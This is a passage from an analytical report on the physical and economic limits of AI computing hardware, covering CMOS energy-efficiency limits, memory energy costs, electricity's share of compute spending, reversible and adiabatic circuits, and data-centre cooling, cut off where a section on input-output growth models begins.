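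Ho and colleagues estimated a more practical limit, for chips that use CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all present processors. They assumed 4-bit arithmetic at about room temperature and added up two losses:

**energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × transistors switched) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires charged × voltage²)**

Each input has a range, from the best value that physics might allow to one close to present practice.

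| Input | Most favourable | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Transistors switched per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F/m | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

**Switching.** A CMOS transistor stores a little energy when it switches and loses nearly all of it as heat when it switches back. The range for this energy starts at about ten times the Landauer limit, to allow for reliability. The number of transistors that switch per operation ranges from 30 to 3,000. The lower figure assumes a 4-bit multiplier, which needs at least 300 transistors, with a tenth of them changing state at each step, as is typical. The upper figure assumes ten times as many transistors, all switching, because real chips also need circuits to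 control the arithmetic. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs. Switching alone would limit efficiency to between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J.

**Wires.** Sending a signal along a wire means charging it and later discharging it, which loses energy equal to its capacitance times the voltage squared. Thinner wires don't help much, because capacitance per metre hardly changes with scale. Ho and colleagues found that it stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022. Better insulation could reduce it by a factor of four at most, so their allowance for a tenfold reduction is generous. Wires can become shorter as transistors shrink, and voltage can also fall. In theory transistors can switch at 0.036 volts,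 but the current through a transistor that is "on" would then be only about four times the current through one that is "off", which is too small a difference for complex circuits. Studies of real circuits find that energy use is lowest near 0.2 volts. Multiplying the extremes in the table gives 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. (The published range, 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸, doesn't quite match its own inputs.)

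Transistors also leak a little current when they are off. With older, flat transistors, a chip the size of the H100 would lose about 520 watts to leakage, most of its 700-watt power budget. The fin-shaped transistors that chipmakers adopted in the 2010s would reduce that to about 0.01 watts. Ho and colleagues left leakage out because this is small compared with the 0.2 watts that a chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second at 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J would use for switching and wires. This is reasonable unless voltages become very low, since leakage then uses a larger share of the energy.

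They combined the two losses by drawing random values from each range, giving equal weight to each factor of ten, and calculating the efficiency for each draw. **The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule.** The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, which gives a range of about 9 × 10¹⁴ to 2.4 × 10¹⁶. The midpoint for switching alone is near 1.8 × 10¹⁶, as is the midpoint for wires alone. The combined estimate is lower because the losses add up, and the larger one mostly determines the result of each draw.

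For 16-bit numbers the estimate is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, a sixteenth as much, because the work in a simple multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² sixteen-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues therefore gave a 50% chance that CMOS efficiency will stop improving before it rises another 207-fold, and they put the likely range for the total further improvement at 50-fold to 1,000-fold.

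That 50% depends entirely on the input ranges, and the chip industry's plans are near the pessimistic end of those ranges. The industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues used projects voltages of 0.6 volts and wires about 190 nanometres long in 2037, with no fall in capacitance. With those values and 300 wires per operation (the middle of the range), the limit would be about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ four-bit operations per joule, a twentieth of the central estimate. Reaching the central estimate would require lower voltages and much smaller circuits than the industry expects in the 2030s.

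### Progress since the H100

Chips released since the H100 have achieved only a small part of the estimated 200-fold improvement. The table gives peak rates without sparsity, a technique that inflates advertised rates by skipping some of the arithmetic.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per joule | 4-bit operations per joule | Power counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.4 × 10¹² | n/a | Chip |
| AMD MI355X | 1.8 × 10¹² | 7.2 × 10¹² | Chip |
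| AMD MI455X | up to 2.5 × 10¹² | up to 2.0 × 10¹³ | Chip, at 2 kW or more |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1.6 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10¹³ | Whole site |
| Estimated CMOS limit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | Chip |

The MI355X figures use the 1,400-watt power rating in SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI355X*. AMD gives peak speeds for the MI455X but not its power, which ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* puts at more than 2 kilowatts. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips, which is 2.5 kilowatts of site power per chip. The speeds are theoretical peaks, and real workloads are expected to get significantly less, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (2026).

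Rubin's figures include the power used by cooling and other equipment, so the chip must be more efficient than the table shows. Epoch AI estimates that chips use 41% of the power at GB200 sites. If Rubin chips use between 41% and 80% of their site's power, they perform 2.0–3.9 × 10¹² sixteen-bit operations per joule, or 1.4 to 2.8 times as many as the H100. That leaves room for a further 75- to 150-fold improvement.

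At the pace reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), chips would reach the central estimate of the limit around 2040. If efficiency doubled only every 2.7 years, they would reach it in the mid-2040s. A limit five times higher or lower would move the 2040 date by about five years. The limit therefore matters little over the next five years, but forecasters looking at the second half of the century have to account for it.

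Four-bit efficiency has risen faster because designers have devoted more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic. The MI355X performs four times as many operations at 4 bits as at 16, while the MI455X performs eight times as many and Rubin almost nine. Ho and colleagues assumed this ratio would be 16 at the limit, so 4-bit efficiency has more room to improve, by a factor of about 240 to 340.

Published limits on the energy per operation are hard to compare when they omit the numerical precision. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum for CMOS at about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation and concludes that progress is already flattening. It cites Ho and colleagues for the figure, but their central estimates are 0.2 femtojoules at 4 bits and 3.4 at 16 bits. A Rubin site at its peak uses about 71 femtojoules per 4-bit operation, including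 cooling, so 100 cannot be a general minimum.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

The wire term in the model also explains why moving data uses so much energy. The wires inside an arithmetic circuit are less than a micrometre long, while a number from memory has to travel millimetres or centimetres. At 0.7 volts, charging and discharging one centimetre of wire to send a signal takes about a picojoule (10⁻¹² joules), and a 16-bit number needs 16 such signals. Each signal therefore uses several times the 0.15 picojoules that Ho and colleagues give for a 16-bit operation.

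*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses measured H100 values of 0.52 picojoules per 16-bit FLOP and 11.68 picojoules per bit read from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Reading one 16-bit number therefore takes 187 picojoules, about the same energy as 360 operations. *RPU* (2026) cites the manufacturer's figure of 3.44 picojoules per bit for a newer generation of HBM. At that rate, reading a 16-bit number would still take about 100 times as much energy as one operation on it.

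The share of energy a chip uses to move data depends on how often it uses each number it reads. When a chip multiplies two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, it uses each number in thousands of operations. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) measured this case on Nvidia's B200 with 8-bit numbers and found that moving data took only 17.9% of the energy. Most of that went on movement within and between the processor's two halves, and just 3.8% on reads from HBM. They cut the share used to move data to 12.6% by having the chip work on larger blocks at a time. Because the chip was running at its power limit, the energy saved let it run about 5% faster.

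Generating text allows much less reuse. The model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. With one user, the chip performs only two operations with each weight it reads. At Vartziotis and colleagues' values, reading memory would then use 99% of the energy. When the chip serves many users together, it can read each weight once for all of them, and with about 180 users the arithmetic would use as much energy as reading the weights.

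But each conversation needs its own cache of earlier text. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that for a 128,000-token conversation with the small model Llama 3 8B, this cache would take 17.2 gigabytes, more than the 16 gigabytes of the model itself. Long conversations therefore keep memory traffic high no matter how many users a chip serves.

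Memory seems to take up to about a third of an AI chip's power. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, measured memory drawing up to 248 watts in Nvidia's H200, or 35% of the chip's 700-watt budget. *Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026) estimates that memory takes at most 6% while a model reads a prompt and 33% while it writes an answer.

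Memory would matter far more near the CMOS limit, which Ho and colleagues estimated counting only the short wires around the arithmetic circuits. At 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, reading one 4-bit number from today's HBM would use as much energy as 65,000 operations. Even in the large matrix multiplication, where each number read from HBM serves about 8,000 operations, the reads would reduce efficiency to about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, a ninth of the limit. Chips can approach the limit only if memory also becomes far more efficient or programs reuse each number much more.

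### What better designs can recover

Placing memory close to the processor has already saved a lot of energy. Patel and Singh cite an older figure for ordinary memory of 1,300–2,600 picojoules per 64-bit read, or 20–40 per bit, which is 6 to 12 times as much as recent HBM uses. *RPU* breaks down the 3.44 picojoules per bit that HBM still needs. Opening a row of memory cells takes 0.18 and the interface to the processor takes 0.25, so most of the energy goes to the wires that run across each memory chip and up through the stack. A smaller stack has shorter wires, and the design that *RPU* proposes would use 1.45 picojoules per bit. It would also cost 1.81 times as much per gigabyte, which is a serious drawback because memory already makes up most of the cost of an AI chip's components.

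*Upright DRAM on Logic* proposes mounting memory chips on their edges directly above the processor, which would reduce the energy per token by only 13–18%. The memory itself would use about 2% less energy, since it would still have to read the same data. Most of the saving would come from finishing sooner, because a processor draws power even while it waits.

Designers can also put arithmetic circuits inside the memory, so the data doesn't have to travel to the processor. But the memory still has to open its rows and read its cells. In *Sangam* (2025), a design of this kind, reading data uses most of the energy, while computation and communication together use only 5–20%.

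Lower precision saves energy on both arithmetic and data. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers cuts the amount of data by a factor of 4 and, in the model, the energy used for arithmetic by a factor of 16. According to Patel and Singh, existing methods can compress a neural network's weights to 3 or 4 bits with little loss of accuracy. Intermediate results are harder to compress, because in large networks a few of them are about a hundred times larger than the rest. Precision also can't fall much further, since 4 bits can be halved only twice more.

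Software and system design can raise useful work per joule much faster than peak efficiency rises. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that Rubin systems complete up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as Nvidia's previous generation when running AI agents. This is Nvidia's own measurement of a favourable case, and peak FLOP/J rose by far less. A gain that large is possible because the older systems spent much of their time and power waiting for data. Once a chip keeps its arithmetic circuits busy, further gains have to come from improving the circuits and the memory.

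### The cost of electricity alone

An efficiency limit becomes a minimum price once electricity has a price. A megawatt-hour is 3.6 × 10⁹ joules, so at $50 per megawatt-hour a dollar buys 7.2 × 10⁷ joules:

**FLOP per dollar of electricity = FLOP/J × 7.2 × 10⁷**

At the estimated CMOS limit, a dollar would buy about 3 × 10²³ four-bit operations. The table compares the limit with the peak efficiency of a Rubin site at the same precision. The 8-bit limit uses the same rule as the 16-bit limit.

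| Precision | Operations per dollar of electricity, Rubin | At the CMOS limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²³ | 340 |
| 8-bit | 5.0 × 10²⁰ | 8.5 × 10²² | 170 |
| 16-bit | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.1 × 10²² | 180 |

The limit applies only to the chip, whereas Rubin's figures include the whole site. If a future site drew 2.44 times as much power as its chips, as GB200 sites do at their peak, a dollar would buy 1.4 × 10²³ four-bit operations at the limit. If electricity cost $21 per megawatt-hour, the lowest solar price after ten doublings of production, the chip-only figure would rise to 8 × 10²³.

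In the one-gigawatt example, a dollar buys about 4 × 10¹⁸ eight-bit operations, counting hardware and all other costs. If electricity were the only cost, the limit of CMOS efficiency would allow about 20,000 times as many. Computing could therefore become thousands of times cheaper before reaching that limit, but nearly all of the savings would have to come from cheaper hardware.

The CMOS limit also matters for Cotra's projection that operations per dollar would level off after a millionfold improvement. About a 270,000-fold improvement remained in 2025. With CMOS chips and electricity at $50, operations per dollar would reach only about a tenth of her cap even if the hardware were free. Reaching the cap would take much cheaper electricity, a CMOS limit well above the central estimate, or a different technology. Her cap is therefore more optimistic than price trends alone suggest.

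### What the limit leaves out

Ho and colleagues defined CMOS narrowly, excluding analogue computing, optical links, chips that compute inside their memory, new materials such as carbon nanotubes, and reversible computing, which avoids most of the erasure that requires energy under Landauer's argument. Optical links would reduce one of the largest energy losses because a light signal doesn't have to charge a long wire, but converting data to light and back also takes energy.

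Alternatives to CMOS may offer less than their targets suggest. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) sets a target for new devices of 1–100 femtojoules per operation, by its estimate 100 to 10,000 times less than today's systems use. A Rubin site is already within that range at 4 bits, and even 1 femtojoule is about five times the energy per operation in the central estimate for CMOS. Meeting the target therefore doesn't require replacing CMOS, though new devices might reach 1 femtojoule sooner or at lower cost.

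The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a chip cooled with liquid nitrogen to 77 kelvin could erase a bit with about a quarter of the energy needed at room temperature, roughly 300 kelvin. On Earth, a refrigerator would have to pump that heat back up to room temperature. Even an ideal refrigerator would bring the total to 300/77, or 3.9, times the chip's energy use, which cancels the gain. Cooling could still help practical chips, because the minimum voltage also falls with temperature and wire losses depend on the square of the voltage. If voltage fell in proportion to temperature, the total energy, including that used by an ideal refrigerator, would drop to about a quarter of what the chip uses at room temperature. Real refrigerators need considerably more energy than ideal ones, so the saving would be smaller.

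The limit applies to operations, and better algorithms can produce the same answer with fewer of them. *The Price of Progress* estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year. If that continued for five years, it would reduce the energy per answer as much as the whole 200-fold improvement in chips. Nobody has established a comparable physical limit for algorithms, partly because nobody knows the fewest operations a given task requires. Estimates of the recent pace cover only a few years of rapid growth and give little indication of how long it can last.

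## How spending divides between hardware and energy

Within limits, a chip's owner can run it more slowly to use less energy per operation, but then gets less work from hardware that costs the same. The cheapest speed balances the energy saved against the work lost, and it determines how spending would divide between hardware and energy if either became much cheaper.

### The cheapest speed

Suppose a machine costs p dollars per second to own, whether it runs fast or slowly. This rental price covers the capital charge on the chips, the building and upkeep. If the machine performs s operations per second, each operation costs p/s in hardware. The energy cost of each operation has a part e that no slowing can remove and a part q·s that grows in proportion to speed:

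**cost per operation = p/s + e + q·s**

The product of p/s and q·s is pq at every speed. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the cost is lowest when p/s equals q·s:

**cheapest speed = √(p/q)**

**lowest cost per operation = e + 2√(pq)**

Suppose hardware costs 8 cents for some amount of work and speed-dependent energy costs 2 cents. Doubling the speed halves the hardware cost and doubles the energy cost, so each is 4 cents and the total falls from 10 cents to 8. Doubling the speed again brings hardware to 2 cents and energy to 8, which raises the total back to 10.

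At the cheapest speed, the total cost is e + 2√(pq). Energy accounts for all of e and half of the second term, so it is at least half of the total. If e is large, cheaper hardware makes energy nearly the whole cost. Suppose e is 5 cents and 2√(pq) is 10 cents. Energy is then 67% of the total. If hardware becomes 100 times cheaper, the second term falls to 1 cent and the total falls from 15 cents to 6, of which energy is 92%. If hardware becomes another 100 times cheaper, the total falls only to 5.1 cents, of which energy is 99%.

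### Hanson's equal split

Reversible computing avoids erasing information. In *A Future Of Pipes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2013) worked out that in the ideal case, where e is zero, half of the budget goes on hardware and half on energy and cooling, no matter how cheap either becomes.

If e is zero, hardware that is 100 times cheaper makes computation only 10 times cheaper, because the owner buys more machines and runs each at a tenth of its former speed. Each operation then takes ten times as much machine time, at a hundredth of the price, and uses a tenth as much energy. Hanson says that gains from better gates have to be split between running more slowly and doing more operations. If hardware kept improving by 49% a year, the recent rate for AI chips, and q did not change, the number of operations per dollar would rise by only 22% a year, and the cost per operation would halve every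 3.5 years instead of every 1.7.

The split depends on how steeply energy use rises with speed. Suppose the speed-dependent part grows as s to the power α. Slowing down by 1% then raises the hardware cost by about 1% and lowers the energy cost by about α%. At the cheapest speed these changes cancel out, so hardware must cost α times as much as energy. With e at zero:

**energy's share of the cost = 1/(1 + α)**

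| α | Energy's share | Fall in cost if hardware is 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10-fold |
| 2 | 33% | 22-fold |
| 3 | 25% | 32-fold |
| 16 | 6% | 76-fold |

An α of 2 roughly describes an ordinary chip that runs faster at a higher voltage. The energy per switch grows with the square of the voltage, and over part of the range the speed rises roughly in proportion to the voltage. An α of 16 would give electricity the 6% share it has today. Running 10% faster would then raise the energy per operation more than fourfold, so in practice the chip would have a speed limit.

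### Why electricity is only 6% of the bill today

Part of the gap comes from what each figure counts as energy. Hanson's energy half includes the equipment that delivers power and removes heat, and the space it occupies, while the 6% covers only electricity. In the one-gigawatt example, buildings, power and cooling equipment, staff, maintenance and taxes account for $9.8 billion of the $37.6 billion total. Adding all of that to the electricity would raise energy's share to 32%, which is too high because much of the $9.8 billion is unrelated to power or heat.

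The main reason is that chips cannot run much faster. With an α of 2 and today's electricity bill, the cheapest speed would be about twice the present one. Computation would cost 29% less, but each chip would draw eight times as much power. An H100 would need about 5.5 kilowatts instead of 700 watts, and the extra power and cooling equipment would cancel some or all of the saving. Rodolfo Rosini, who runs Vaire Computing, a British company developing reversible chips, describes in Works in Progress how processors hit this "power wall" in the early 2000s. It still limits modern AI chips, as Liu and colleagues found with Nvidia's B200.

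Hardware prices also include scarcity rents and other margins. Halving the price of computing hardware would raise electricity's share of spending from 6% to 9%. But for the present speed to be the cheapest with an α of 2, all costs other than electricity would have to fall about eightfold. Competition between chip sellers could achieve only a small part of that reduction.

### If hardware became 100 times cheaper

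If the computing hardware in the one-gigawatt example became 100 times cheaper and other prices stayed the same, the five-year cost would fall from $37.6 billion to $12.3 billion, making computation only three times cheaper. Buildings, staff and other equipment would then make up 80% of the cost.

If everything except electricity became 100 times cheaper, those other costs would fall from $35.4 billion to $354 million, while the same amount of work would still take $2.2 billion of electricity. Electricity would then be most of the total, so the owner would have a reason to run the machines more slowly. The money saved would depend on how much less energy the slower machines used for the same work.

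| Effect of speed on energy per operation | Cheapest speed, relative to today | Fall in total cost | Energy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15-fold | 86% |
| Half of it is proportional to speed | 57% | 16-fold | 73% |
| All of it is proportional to speed | 40% | 21-fold | 50% |
| All of it grows as the square of speed | 43% | 31-fold | 33% |

The third row shows the cost of computation falling 21-fold, instead of Hanson's tenfold, because today's machines run slower than the speed at which computation is cheapest. The first part of the fall in hardware prices closes this gap. After that, a further hundredfold fall in those prices would make computation ten times cheaper.

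Cheaper hardware would also increase the demand for power. In the first row, a budget that now pays for one gigawatt of computing would pay for about 15 gigawatts. In the third row, the same budget would pay for about 8.5 gigawatts, spread over far more machines.

### How reversible circuits save energy

Each time an ordinary circuit charges and discharges a wire or gate, it loses energy equal to CV², where C is the capacitance and V is the voltage. Half of that energy turns into heat during charging, no matter how good the transistor is.

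An adiabatic circuit raises its supply voltage gradually, so that the voltage across each transistor stays small while current flows. If the rise takes a time T, much longer than RC (the transistor's resistance times the capacitance), the loss is:

**energy lost = (2RC ÷ T) × ½CV²**

Charging a circuit over twice the time halves the current. The heat produced per second is proportional to the square of the current, so it falls to a quarter, and the total heat over the longer charging time is halved. If the charging time T is 20 times RC, the circuit's resistance multiplied by its capacitance, the loss is a tenth of an ordinary circuit's. When the supply voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the supply, which stores the energy for the next cycle.

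The charge can flow back only through an open conducting path, and selecting that path requires information. *RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026), a paper on software for designing such circuits, explains that a gate that has erased its inputs no longer has a path. It therefore loses the full switching energy, about a million times the Landauer limit. Avoiding erasure can thus save energy long before chips approach that limit.

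A computer that kept every intermediate result would soon fill its memory. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) describes a solution Charles Bennett of IBM proposed in 1973. The computer runs a calculation forwards, copies the answer, then runs the calculation backwards to clear its working memory without erasing anything. This takes twice as long. Bennett showed in 1989 that a computer could save much of the extra time by using somewhat more memory.

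Some erasure remains even then. In *Reversible Agents*, Hanson (1992) considered a computer that runs indefinitely with limited memory and observes a changing world. If an observation changes before the computer has reversed the calculations based on it, the computer can no longer reverse them and has to erase the old data. Hanson suspected that this would be the largest cost. A computer could reduce it by quickly summarising each observation in a few stable facts, then reversing the other calculations while the original data were still available.

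Thornton divides the energy a real adiabatic circuit uses per cycle into three parts: one that falls as switching slows, a fixed residue, and leakage that accumulates over time. The first two correspond to q·s and e in the cost formula. Leakage costs a fixed amount per second, so it acts like an addition to the rental price p. Even free hardware would therefore have a cheapest speed, and slowing it further would waste energy. When hardware is so cheap that leakage costs more than the machine, energy's share of spending rises above half and Hanson's equal split no longer holds.

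### The extra hardware and time

Most adiabatic designs carry each signal on a pair of wires with opposite values. Thornton estimates that this roughly doubles the number of transistors. These designs also need a power-clock, a supply whose voltage rises and falls in several staggered phases.

In *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026) simulated adiabatic circuits for one of TSMC's manufacturing processes. Their inverter has six transistors instead of the usual two, and their NAND gate has eight instead of four. Each gate takes a quarter of a clock cycle, so signals that pass through fewer gates must be delayed to arrive with the others. In a circuit that compares two 4-bit numbers, 11 of the 22 gates only add this delay.

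The circuits also lose energy in three ways. Two of these losses occur in every gate and do not shrink as the circuit slows down. One arises because a transistor stops conducting below a certain voltage, so the last of the charge gets stuck. The other arises because both outputs begin to charge before the gate settles on one, which wastes the charge on the wrong output. The third loss occurs in more complex gates, where charge gets trapped between transistors. This trapped charge and the higher resistance of complex gates explain why the comparator saves proportionally less energy than the simpler circuits.

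Hanson's 1992 design reverses nearly all of its computation at full speed. It replaces one processor with 2n processors, each with k blocks of memory, and erases one block every kⁿ cycles. With k = 4 and n = 3, six processors would do the work of one and erase a block every 64 cycles. Using six times as much hardware per operation would raise 2√(pq) in the cost formula by a factor of about 2.4, even if energy costs didn't increase.

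### Simulations and prototypes

The best physical evidence that chips can save energy by reusing it comes from Ice River, a test chip from Vaire. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recycles energy. In an August 2025 test, Vaire found that it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

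Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* measures such savings with an energy recovery factor R, the energy the logic uses divided by the energy it loses as heat. The fraction saved is 1 − 1/R, so an ordinary chip, which saves none of this energy, has an R of 1. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives two values of R for Ice River, one for an adder and one for a simple array of capacitors. The table compares them with simulations by Łukowski and colleagues and an earlier model from Hänninen, Snider and Lent's *Adiabatic CMOS* (2014).

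| Circuit | Evidence | Clock speed | Energy used by an ordinary circuit, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adiabatic CMOS, 32 nm | Model | n/a | about 10 |
| Inverter, 16 nm | Simulation | 100 MHz | 5.2 |
| 2-bit multiplier, 16 nm | Simulation | 100 MHz | 4.9 |
| 4-bit comparator, 16 nm | Simulation | 500 MHz | 2.1 |
| Ice River capacitor array, 22 nm | Measurement | 500 MHz | 1.77 |
| Ice River adder, 22 nm | Measurement | 500 MHz | 1.41 |

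The advantage is smaller for more complex circuits, and smaller in measurements of physical hardware than in simulations. Clarke reports in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that Vaire's simulations had predicted a 50% energy saving, or an R of 2. Hannah Earley, Vaire's co-founder, told Clarke that the company had concentrated on the power supply and kept the logic simple and unoptimised, so a later chip could do better.

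The simulated energy savings from adiabatic gates are probably too high because the comparison assumes that ordinary gates switch on every cycle, as adiabatic ones do. If only a tenth of the ordinary gates switched on each cycle, which is typical of many circuits, the adiabatic inverter would use about twice as much energy as an ordinary one. Gates in busy arithmetic circuits switch more often, so the savings there would be less overstated.

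The gains also exclude the energy that the power-clock uses. At 0.9 volts, Łukowski and colleagues' oscillator draws 1.3 milliwatts before it drives anything, and it can serve about 1,000 gates with little distortion. Split among 1,000 gates, that is about 0.44 femtojoules per gate per cycle, while their inverter uses about 0.1 femtojoules at its best combination of speed and energy, so this oscillator would probably cancel the saving. They suggest that a better design could use the gates' own capacitance as part of the oscillator.

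Other designs aim for a much higher R. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes a circuit that recycles about 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next, giving an R of 30. Boing Boing's *Breakthrough in reversible computing technology* (2025) cites Vaire's plan for a mechanical resonator with 99.97% recovery and Earley's hope of a 4,000-fold improvement within 10 to 15 years. An R of 4,000 means losing 0.025% of the energy per cycle, in the logic and wiring as well as the resonator, compared with the 71% that Ice River's adder loses.

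Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip for 2027 or 2028, according to *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (von Hippel, 2025). In *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, Peddie describes the company's early chips as proofs of concept. Vaire's news page showed no results from a second chip by late September 2026.

### When slower hardware would pay

Earley told von Hippel that halving a chip's clock speed cuts its energy use per second, or power, by a factor of four. The chip also does half as many operations per second, so each operation uses half as much energy. Two slower chips can therefore match one fast chip on half the power. This suits AI, where many chips can share a calculation, but it requires buying twice as many chips.

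At today's prices that would be a bad bargain. If a unit of computation costs $100, with $6 of it for electricity, halving the speed would save $3 on electricity and add $94 to everything else. A simple formula gives the largest increase in hardware that an energy saving can justify:

**worthwhile extra hardware = (energy cost ÷ hardware cost) × fraction of energy saved**

Hardware spending here covers everything except electricity, including the extra machines needed to do the same work when each one is slower. Today, even a chip that used no energy would justify spending only 6% more on hardware per operation. If hardware prices fell a hundredfold, as in the example, energy would cost 6.2 times as much as hardware. Ice River's 29% energy saving would then justify spending 2.8 times as much on hardware, and an R of 30 would justify spending seven times as much.

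Reversible chips could pay for themselves sooner where heat is the problem. Earley and others argue that cooler chips can sit closer together, which saves space and means data travels less far. If a chip is at its power limit, using 29% less energy per operation would also let it do 41% more operations in the same time, provided its circuits could run that fast. Adiabatic circuits save energy by running slowly, so a design would have to save much more energy than Ice River does to gain speed this way. Rosini acknowledges that the extra complexity of reversible logic offsets some of the savings, and says the chips will make commercial sense once Vaire reduces that complexity.

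Thornton thinks a general-purpose processor based on the technology is unlikely. Thornton expects conventional circuits to handle control and the technology to suit repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy. AI arithmetic is a good example of such calculations.

### Hanson's date of 2035

In 2013, Hanson expected the switch to reversible computing around 2035, when the energy used per gate operation would reach the Landauer limit. In 1992, he had expected energy losses to pass roughly the same threshold by 2015. The earlier forecast assumed that losses would fall tenfold every five years, or halve every 1.5 years. Chip efficiency improved at that pace until 2000, but has since taken about 2.7 years to double.

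The 2035 date is also too early by Hanson's own test. Today's gates use 10³ to 10⁶ times as much energy as the Landauer limit, so reaching the limit by 2035 would require efficiency to improve at least 2.2-fold every year. At the 40% a year that Epoch AI measured for AI hardware, reaching it would take 20 to 40 years, and CMOS would probably hit its own limits first.

The value of reversible circuits depends more on when energy becomes a large part of the cost than on the Landauer limit. Thornton's argument shows that these circuits can save energy well above that limit, but the cost formula shows that they can do so without lowering total cost. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year and all other costs per operation fall at the rate of recent chip prices, energy's share will rise very slowly, reaching half around 2070. If efficiency stops improving in 2040, near the central estimate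 for CMOS, and other costs keep falling, energy's share will reach half around 2045.

These dates depend on short price records and a constant price of electricity, but they suggest that Hanson's date is at least ten years too early for AI data centres. Vaire's staff believe all computation will be reversible in 15 years, which is also hard to reconcile with the trends. Small battery-powered devices could switch to reversible computing earlier, because their owners pay much more for each joule.

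### Cooling a city of computers

Hanson applied the equal split to a future city packed with computing hardware. He expected reactors and superconducting cables to make energy supplies compact, but saw no good replacement for pushing cool fluid past hot machines. Pipes would therefore take up roughly half of the city's volume.

This argument is weakest where it moves from half of the budget to half of the volume. A dollar spent on pipes doesn't buy the same volume as a dollar spent on chips, and part of the half spent on energy would pay for power plants that could be outside the city. But if e is well above zero, energy and cooling would take more than half of the budget, and the pipes might need more space than Hanson estimated.

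Hanson's argument about size is stronger. A larger city has less surface per unit of volume through which to bring in coolant, because its surface grows with the square of its width and its volume with the cube. Hanson describes a design that eases this constraint using pipes that branch like blood vessels, with a few wide ones feeding many narrow ones. The share of the city's volume taken up by pipes then grows only with the logarithm of that volume, because each doubling of the city adds one more size of pipe, which takes up the same additional share of the space. The pressure needed to push the fluid also grows logarithmically.

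Suppose pipes fill 10% of a small city, and each doubling of the city's size adds two percentage points to that share. A city a thousand times larger would be 30% pipes, and one a million times larger would be 50%. The share cannot grow forever, since it would reach 100% after 45 doublings, but by then the city would be more than 30 trillion times its original size.

Hanson argues that larger cities could afford the pipes they need. Economists often model a city's output as proportional to its activity raised to a power slightly above one. With a power of 1.1, a city a thousand times larger would produce twice as much per unit of activity. The cost of pipes per unit of activity grows only logarithmically, so output would eventually outgrow it and could pay for the pipes as long as they still fitted.

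The design also assumes a large reservoir of cool air or water outside the city. If cooling water warms by 10°C on its way through, a city that uses a terawatt needs about 24,000 cubic metres of it every second, more than the average flow of the Mississippi.

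## Growth limits if machines do all the work

Most forecasts of chip and power supply assume that people build and run the factories, so growth depends partly on how fast companies can train engineers and technicians. If AI and robots could do all of this work, growth would depend on how quickly a set of mines, factories and power plants could build a second set. Estimates based on government statistics suggest that physical output could then double about once a year with present techniques, compared with once every few decades now.

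### Input-output tables

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other. Christ's *A Review of Input-Output Analysis* describes it as a grid with one row and one column for each sector. Each entry gives the goods and services that flowed from one sector to another over a stated period, so the column for aircraft makers includes the aluminium they bought. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

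These tables cover goods that industries use up. To estimate growth, a forecaster also needs to know how much equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. If households consume nothing, every good must then satisfy:

**yearly output = amount used up in production + amount replacing worn-out equipment + growth rate × amount held as equipment**

The Von Neumann growth rate is the highest rate at which the supply of all goods can grow at once. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it. No economy can sustain faster growth with the same techniques, because it would run short of some good.

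### A two-sector example

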